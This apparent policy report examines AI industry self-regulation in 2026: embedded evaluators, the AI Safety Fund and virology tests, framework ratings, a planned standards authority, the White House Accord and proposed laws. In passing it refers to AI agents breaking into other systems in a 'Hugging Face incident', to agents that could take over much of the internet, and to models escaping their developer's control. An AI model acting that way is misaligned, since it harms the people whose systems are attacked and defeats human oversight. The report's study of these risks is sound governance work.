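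From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It saw data on training and computing power, test results for internal models and the company's forecasts, and it interviewed staff. METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to the German version in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, particularly because much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

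Anthropic defended the deletions by saying the material could help other developers advance. This reason is commercial but also serious, since instructions for speeding up AI research could be dangerous if a careless company had them. It is also nearly impossible for an outsider to check. METR responded by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

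OpenAI's agreements contain two restrictions that go beyond ordinary redaction. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish those results. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce found a problem in an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face incident, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish it.

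Terms have still improved since the summer. In the July and August pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Transluce can now report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Outside researchers also depend on employees being willing to talk. Before the November announcement, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which version is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become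 afraid to speak, and whichever version is right, that fear would make interviews with them of little use.

### Security and dependence

Developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. Each person given access to a company's code or training methods is also someone a thief could bribe or impersonate. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had staff accompany the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. Reuters reported that companies had also discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

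Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to test their security. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But a precaution such as an escort may discourage an employee from speaking frankly, and a ban on working at two companies would be hard on a field with few experienced people.

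The evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to fix with rules of this kind. OpenAI decides which Transluce staff can enter its offices and whether they get the extra access they ask for. Transluce can appeal to executives and to the board's safety committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

Business ties add to the doubt. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group when Anthropic chose Faculty, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work may be just as useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it is a poor basis for an independent verdict on the company.

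Apollo, SecureBio and Faculty also received second-round grants from the Fund, and within a year all three had agreed to evaluate one of its backers from the inside. The worry that the Fund's grantees might have to judge its backers is therefore no longer hypothetical. Apollo's complaint about OpenAI is some evidence that a group in this position will still criticise a backer in public, even while its staff work in that backer's offices.

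## Is the money enough, does it arrive in time, and do developers act on the results?

The AI Safety Fund is large compared with the Frontier Model Forum's own revenue. Its $12 million is six times the $2 million in revenue that the Forum reported for its 2024 financial year, and four times the $3 million it reported for 2025. But the $12 million has had to cover several years of grants. The Fund has awarded $9.2 million in the roughly three years since its launch, or about $3 million a year.

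### The size of the Fund

The Fund is tiny compared with its backers' income. Microsoft reported revenue of about $212 billion, or about $24 million an hour, for the financial year that ended in June 2023, shortly before the Fund's launch. It took in the equivalent of the whole Fund every half hour. The comparison isn't very fair, because most of that revenue had nothing to do with frontier AI and Microsoft had to pay its costs from it.

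It is fairer to compare the Fund with what companies set aside for safety. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which would pay for the whole Fund in about 22 days. But this is only a plan, and some of the money may go to work Anthropic would have done anyway.

In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, while the American equivalent, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said in February 2025 that it planned to give about $40 million for technical AI safety research within five months.

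| Compared with the Fund's $12 million | Amount | Multiple of the Fund | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's predecessor, 2024 | Up to $10 million | 0.8 | Partly, since it also covers a public body's own staff |
| Alignment Project | About $36 million | 3 | Yes, both make grants to outside researchers |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | 3.3 | Yes, for the same reason |
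| Britain's taskforce, 2023 | About $125 million | 10 | Partly, as with CAISI |
| Anthropic's safety plan, per year | $200 million | 17 | Partly, since it may include the company's own work |
| Microsoft's revenue, 2023 | $212 billion | 17,700 | No |

The number of applicants is a better guide than any of these figures to how much money the research needs. The Fund supported 11 of more than 100 proposals in its second round, at an average of $473,000 each. Supporting 30 at that average would have cost about $14.2 million, more than the Fund has ever had. Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but more than one in ten of all the proposals probably deserved money.

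Whether the money is enough also depends on the kind of research. If SecureBio's first grant was average in size and covered the full cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, each of the 322 questions cost about $1,000, which is cheap for a test that several of the world's largest companies have used. A laboratory trial with volunteers costs much more, and the one that the Forum helped pay for was funded outside the Fund. The Fund therefore has enough money for sets of questions, but probably not for many of the larger experiments that would show whether a high score means real danger.

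### Twenty-two months from proposal to result

Applicants to the Fund's second round submitted proposals in January 2025 and waited ten months for an answer. A project that started immediately and used its full year would have finished in November 2026, 22 months after the proposal. The table lists those dates alongside some leading models and their scores on the virology test.

| Date | Stage of the second round | Models and virology scores |
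|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Proposals due | Best model: 35.4% |
| April to August 2025 | Applicants wait | o3: 44%; Claude Opus 4.1: 43% |
| November 2025 | Awards | Claude Opus 4.5: 48% |
| April to June 2026 | Research under way | GPT-5.5: 52%; GPT-5.6 Sol: about 54% |
| November 2026 | One-year limit | Claude Opus 5 already four months old |

The January score comes from a draft safety framework by xAI (2025), and the other 2025 scores come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The 2026 scores come from SecureBio's test of a version of GPT-5.5 before its release and from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Different people ran these tests, so small differences between scores mean little. But the best score rose by about 19 points in the 17 months to June 2026. A researcher who planned in January 2025 to measure the leading model at the time would have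 published a result about a model that few people still used.

Part of the delay was bad luck, because the Meridian Institute closed halfway through. But the Alignment Project announced its grants about five months after applications closed, even though it had eight times as many applications to read.

A good set of test questions stays useful longer than any one model's score. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only eight days in April 2026, but it could compare the model with human experts because it already had the virology test's questions and the experts' answers. GPT-5.5 beat every expert who had taken the test. It was the second model to do so, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

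Methods stay useful for even longer. SecureBio used the virology test as the model for two newer tests, one on molecular biology and one on dangerous human pathogens. The virology test's strict scoring rule has also proved useful. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI first used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so the scores showed no improvement. Under the rule SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

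As safeguards improve, even a good test can become harder for outsiders to run, because models refuse to answer its questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio got clearer results from GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had switched off some of its filters. Grants from the Fund don't include that access.

### Citing a test, running it and acting on it

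A developer can mention a test in a policy, run it on a model, or use the result to decide how to protect or release that model. Mentioning it takes almost no effort. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their safety frameworks or in reports on major models. In December 2025 xAI, which is not a member of the Forum, also listed the Forum's red-teaming protocols among the standards it refers to. These references do not show that any developer changed a model.

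There is good evidence that developers run the virology test. Epoch AI found it to be one of the three most common public benchmarks in developers' reports on biological risk. Reed and colleagues compared how three companies reported it in spring 2025.

| | OpenAI, o3 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Early, one correct answer | Select every correct answer | Early, one correct answer |
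| Gave the human experts' score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gave labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |

Readers could not have used these reports to compare the three models. Reed and colleagues also checked the reports against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. They found seven criteria that none of the companies met, including saying in concrete terms what result would have proved the company's conclusion about its model wrong. Reed and colleagues chose these companies because they were among the most open, so others probably reported less.

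Developers have kept using the test or something close to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 included a section on it in February. A later OpenAI report lists what is probably the same test, described as virology troubleshooting questions with several correct answers.

Cases in which the result triggered a safeguard are much harder to find. Anthropic came closest with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its report on the model, Anthropic treated the experts' average of 22.1% as a threshold of concern, but it considered the test saturated because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already passed that threshold. Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also passed it. Only Opus 4 got the stricter protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), according to a summary of the *System card*.

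Other tests distinguished Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, most importantly a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, with only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.70 times the control score), and people with Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times, and it decided that Opus 4 was too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This caution was reasonable because each group had only eight to ten people. The virology test played at most a supporting part in the decision, and there is no sign that the Fund paid for the trial.

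OpenAI's case is similar. In April 2025 it decided that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, despite the model's strong result on the virology test. Three months later, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a product from the same model family, as High in biology and added safeguards (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025)). The virology results may have contributed to that change, but no public evidence shows that they did.

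The most direct use of the test, a score limit proposed by xAI, never came into force. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI said that its safeguards would be adequate only if its models stayed within set scores, and gave 15% as an example for the virology test. The best model at the time scored more than twice that. In the final version that August, xAI kept the test on its list of benchmarks but set no limit for it. Instead, it required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, from a set it had built with SecureBio.

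The change is defensible because a rule about restricted questions tests the safeguards directly, whereas a low score on the virology test might mean only that the model was refusing to help honest virologists. But xAI also replaced a limit that outsiders could check with an internal test. The month before, it had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, despite having promised openness at an international summit in Seoul (Fortune, 2025). By 2026 the company, now SpaceXAI, was citing biology tests by another firm, LatchBio, and said that refusing routine biological work was as serious a risk as aiding misuse.

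Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic also puts less weight on whether a model passes a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. That may be sensible when models pass most tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell which result would have changed the decision.

Anthropic already assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so another high score on the virology test would not change its assessment of those models. It is still unclear whether a model could stand in for expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to develop new tests of this with third parties. Developing these tests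 would be a good use of the Fund's remaining money.

SecureBio's tests may have had less effect than other material it gave developers. Mueller and Donoughe say it supplied lists of dangerous topics and datasets for filtering what a model learns in training, and that these directly informed the design of several frontier models. But they don't name the models, no developer seems to have confirmed the effect, and it isn't clear whether the Fund paid for any of this work.

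### Ratings of developers' safety frameworks

If better tests led companies to make firmer promises, those promises should appear in their safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will handle severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of these policies against 65 weighted criteria. It took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

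Each criterion could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that said it "may" do something scored lower than one that said it would. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four parts, and another did so for the fourth. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
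| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Yes, through Google |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | No |

The Forum's members average 24% and the other six companies 14%. Membership may help, but it is just as likely that large companies with big safety teams both write better policies and join the Forum.

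The column on risk analysis is the most relevant to the Fund because it covers thresholds, which set out what a company will measure and what protection a given result will require. This was the weakest area across the industry. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry at the same time. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

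These scores are some evidence against the idea that better tests produce firmer commitments, but they are inconclusive. SaferAI judged documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. It assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has since replaced. It had also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Other raters rank some companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. No one has compared the frameworks of companies that use the Fund's tests with those of similar companies that don't.

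A missing test is also seldom the reason a company's promise is vague. In 2025, a company could have promised stricter protections for any model that scored above the experts. Every leading model would then have needed them immediately, which may be why no company made that promise.

### What the grantees did next

Supporters can reply that a small fund doesn't need to change companies' policies by itself. It can pay for risky early work on a method, and others will support the method once it has proved useful.

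SecureBio fits this description well. According to Mueller and Donoughe, its AI team tripled in 2025. It won a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, licensed its tests to several developers, and took on work for CAISI and the EU's AI Office. The virology test came up repeatedly at a House of Representatives committee hearing. By 2026 SecureBio was testing OpenAI's models before their release.

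That work has produced findings a company can use. After OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, SecureBio tested how well the model's safeguards distinguished high-risk questions from harmless ones. The model answered 99% of the harmless questions properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio published the results but did not report whether OpenAI had narrowed the gap.

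Nemesys Insights also found paying work with Amazon and Reflection. It is hard to tell how much of this the Fund caused, because SecureBio had other supporters and developers might have hired both groups anyway. The Forum has named only these two first-round grantees, and it probably chose successes.

The second round looks less like seed funding. In May 2025, six months before Faculty's award, Anthropic was already using biology tests it had built with Faculty. FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology, was in all three reports that Reed and colleagues examined that spring. In these cases the Fund backed groups whose methods developers had already adopted. That lowers the risk of wasting a grant, but it also makes developers' later use of the groups' work weak evidence of the Fund's effect.

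## Can bodies run by developers stand in for public regulation?

A developer that dislikes the result of a safety test can often release the model anyway. A reluctant company will act on the result only if someone else can stop the release or make it expensive. That could be a government, or the rest of the industry acting through a body that the companies set up and fund. The second arrangement is self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules, with or without the backing of a public authority.

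### How an industry polices itself

When a company in a dangerous business has a serious accident, customers and lawmakers become suspicious of its competitors too. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the largest AI firms as "hostages of one another", because a reckless release by one can push the rest to follow and a single disaster could discredit them all.

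An industry body can make use of this shared interest by writing standards, so that members know what to expect of each other, and sending inspectors to check who meets them. Executives generally dislike looking careless in front of their peers, so a poor inspection result may be enough to change a company's behaviour. If it isn't, the body can fine the company or expel it.

The usual problem is free riding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies can each delay a model for more testing. A delay costs the company $100 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would cost each of the six $5 billion in lost business. One company's delay is worth $50 million to that company and $300 million to the six combined. If all six delay, each pays $100 million and gains $300 million. But any one of them would do better not to delay while the other five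 do, because it would save $100 million and give up only $50 million.

A penalty can fix this if it is large enough:

p × F > c − b

Here p is the chance that the body catches a company that breaks the rule, F is the fine, c is what the company saves by breaking it, and b is what the company loses from the greater risk of disaster. In the example, c − b is $50 million. If the body catches one breach in four, the fine has to be more than $200 million to deter a breach. Many industry bodies would find it hard to impose such a fine on the members who fund them.

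Self-regulation can at best protect the public from harms that also hurt the industry, and no fine can solve that problem. Suppose the delay costs $400 million instead, and a disaster would cost the public $50 billion on top of the companies' own losses. The delay is now worth $300 million to the industry and $500 million to everyone else. Society should want it, but the six companies could honestly agree that it isn't worth the money to them.

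### Chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later in the decade, the American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours that members had to sign up to. For the programme's first decade or so, the association did not require outside inspectors to check whether members followed the codes, and it had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

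Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and, after the programme began, improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and then do little.

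In two later papers, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar plants outside the programme but had fewer accidents. One possible explanation is that the industry shared the public's interest in preventing accidents more than its interest in reducing pollution. An explosion damages the company's own plant and makes national news, whereas the cost of routine pollution falls mostly on the people who live nearby.

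Supporters of self-regulation prefer the example of nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Live Science, public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and the failures at one plant hurt the whole industry. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

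INPO sends teams of engineers, many of them borrowed from other operators, to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps its ratings of the plants from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. Joseph Rees, who wrote the INPO history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought this embarrassment in front of peers was very effective. The operators' joint insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

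Even so, INPO needed the backing of a regulator. For years it criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter to the company's leaders, and the most senior executives left. INPO's overall effect on safety is also hard to measure. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the Commission tightened its own rules during the same years.

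The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is closer to a public regulator. It is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, and their fees fund much of its work. But the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them, and expulsion ends most of their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its decisions.

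FINRA's record is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of those who offended lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Critics can fairly say that FINRA lets too many offenders keep working. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, and nobody could do a similar study of AI developers.

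| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Members of the trade association | Every American nuclear operator | Brokerage firms, by law |
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | Visiting teams of engineers | FINRA's own examiners |
| What a bad performer risks | Little | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and a report to its board | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
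| Public authority behind it | Ordinary pollution laws, but no supervisor of the programme | A federal agency that can close plants | A federal agency that supervises FINRA itself |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modeled on FINRA, funded by industry and backed by the American government. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the funding would have to be "substantial" to attract good engineers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

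Later that month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on a regulator of this kind, and that its success would depend on the details of its design. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination in an essay on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

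By late September the three companies were going ahead with the plan without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They had first wanted federal supervision, as Stan relayed, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remained undecided. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but no appointment has become public.

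Without the SEC's role, the plan is much less like FINRA. A brokerage firm obeys FINRA because the law leaves it little choice. An AI company that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave and would lose only some of its reputation. Leaving would be harder if insurers or large customers required the authority's certificate, much as insurance gives INPO's ratings some force, or if governments bought only certified models. There is no public sign that any insurer, large customer or government has agreed to do this.

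In early December 2026 the authority still seems to be a plan. A news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but none of the three companies appears to have confirmed it. A review of the industry's positions by the news site Axios, which Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026) on 2 December, found "no new laws, no real enforcement" since September and did not mention a new standards body. The companies had hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, so they aren't late yet.

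### What the authority would add to the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum pays for research, drafts guidance and helps its members share information, but it publishes no penalties. An authority that certified auditors could impose at least one modest sanction, by withdrawing the certificate of an auditor who was too lenient with a client. The authority would also turn some of the Forum's guidance into requirements. The tests that the AI Safety Fund paid for could then matter more, because developers would have to run them and meet a standard.

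Membership in the industry's arrangements is patchy. The table shows the Forum's members and the companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026.

| Company | Forum | Planned authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not among the planners | Yes |
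| Amazon | Yes | Not among the planners | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not among the planners | No |
| Nvidia | No | Not among the planners | Yes |
| xAI | No | Not among the planners | Yes |

Only three companies appear in all three columns, and no Chinese developer appears in any. Half of the Forum's members are not in the group planning the authority. They may join later, as Amazon and Meta joined the Forum ten months after its launch, but a standard that covers three companies makes free riding easy.

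The closest the Forum's members come to a mutual obligation is their March 2025 agreement to share information on flaws, threats and dangerous abilities. Free riding should be less of a problem here, because a warning about a new jailbreak takes little effort to send and the sender can hope for a useful warning in return. Members have less incentive to share embarrassing news, such as the discovery that their own agents have attacked somebody. Outsiders can't tell how often members report such things, because there seems to be no public count of the warnings exchanged.

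Competition law limits how far rival developers can coordinate. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate the Act, but an agreement to postpone new models might, even if the companies' motive is safety, because it keeps products from customers. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

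Companies can use safety standards against their rivals. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its safety code to discredit a competitor's boiler part. According to The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and said the dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

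FINRA faces less risk from such lawsuits because American courts have sometimes held that close supervision by the SEC takes the place of competition law. An authority with no government supervisor could not count on that protection, so it might avoid the decisions that matter most, such as telling a member to hold back a model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

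The signatories accepted four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets any problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both.

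These precautions are sensible, and the first layer covers the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face break-in that July. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor or standard method of testing. Two companies could therefore pass audits that had little in common. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of these later becoming law.

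The Accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

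The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. Going from a promise to an auditor in three months is also faster than most legislatures could manage. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies don't seem to have promised to publish what their auditors find.

### Audit laws, bills and the EU's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

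EU law also supports a voluntary arrangement, a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to obey the Act. By contrast, a company that refuses to join a purely private body is not bound by that body's rules.

American states have gone less far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would hardly change the decision in the earlier example, where a company saved $100 million by skipping a delay, though bad publicity and the threat of further action might add to the deterrent. Illinois has a law on audits. Another California bill, SB 813, took a middle course. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state approve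 private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This protection would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but it might also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

Congress has passed none of the several proposals before it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It appeared in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Politico obtained the details, which Truthout summarises in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Under Anthropic's bill, independent evaluators overseen by the Commerce Department would judge whether a model was dangerous enough to stop. A halt would require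 a request from the department and an order from a federal court in Washington.

The conditions for a halt are narrow. There would have to be an imminent risk of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. High thresholds protect companies from arbitrary orders, which matters when a government might use a safety law to punish a firm it dislikes. But it is hard to show that a risk is imminent when the model has not been released yet. Truthout adds that developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would give a public system the same funding problem as private audits.

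Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants government to have a larger role. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a public regulator that would set the standards after hearing from industry, government analysts and independent researchers, and could never lower them. The regulator could also act in an emergency, subject to quick court review.

| Measure | Status | Who checks the developer | Strongest consequence |
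|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company chooses | None announced |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The state, mainly from the company's own documents and reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Withdrawal of a model, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| Anthropic's federal bill | Proposal | Evaluators under the Commerce Department | A court order to halt a model |
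| ARI's blueprint | Proposal | A public regulator | Emergency intervention |

### Developers' calls to slow down

Slowing down is the hardest test of self-regulation, because a company that waits can lose customers to competitors. In September, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He said that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. Anthropic promised on its own to admit embedded evaluators, but the rest of his plan depended on other companies and on governments.

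By 30 November, Amodei was asking for a law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI and on how fast the frontier itself may advance. Under his proposal, the government could block models that testers found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks.

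Other developers spoke up on the same day or soon after. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation." Amodei wrote that the only way to make every company comply "is to mandate it in law." Companies rarely argue this openly that their own promises won't be enough.

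Critics doubt bodies run by developers for opposite reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small, specialised models can't. This objection is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone but weaker for rules that apply only above a certain level of ability or spending, though AI safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

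In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should be in charge of slowing it. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses less from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down doesn't go far enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

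Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage voluntarily, but not that it would accept a six-month delay or that its rivals would do the same.

### A substitute, a step or a delay

People who defend self-regulation as a substitute for law think that companies understand the technology better than officials and can change a standard in weeks. They also see INPO as evidence that competitors can be strict with each other when one accident threatens them all. ARI replies in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them." It says that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year. INPO is also an awkward example for defenders of self-regulation, since a federal agency had to close the Peach Bottom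 plant before its owner changed its ways.

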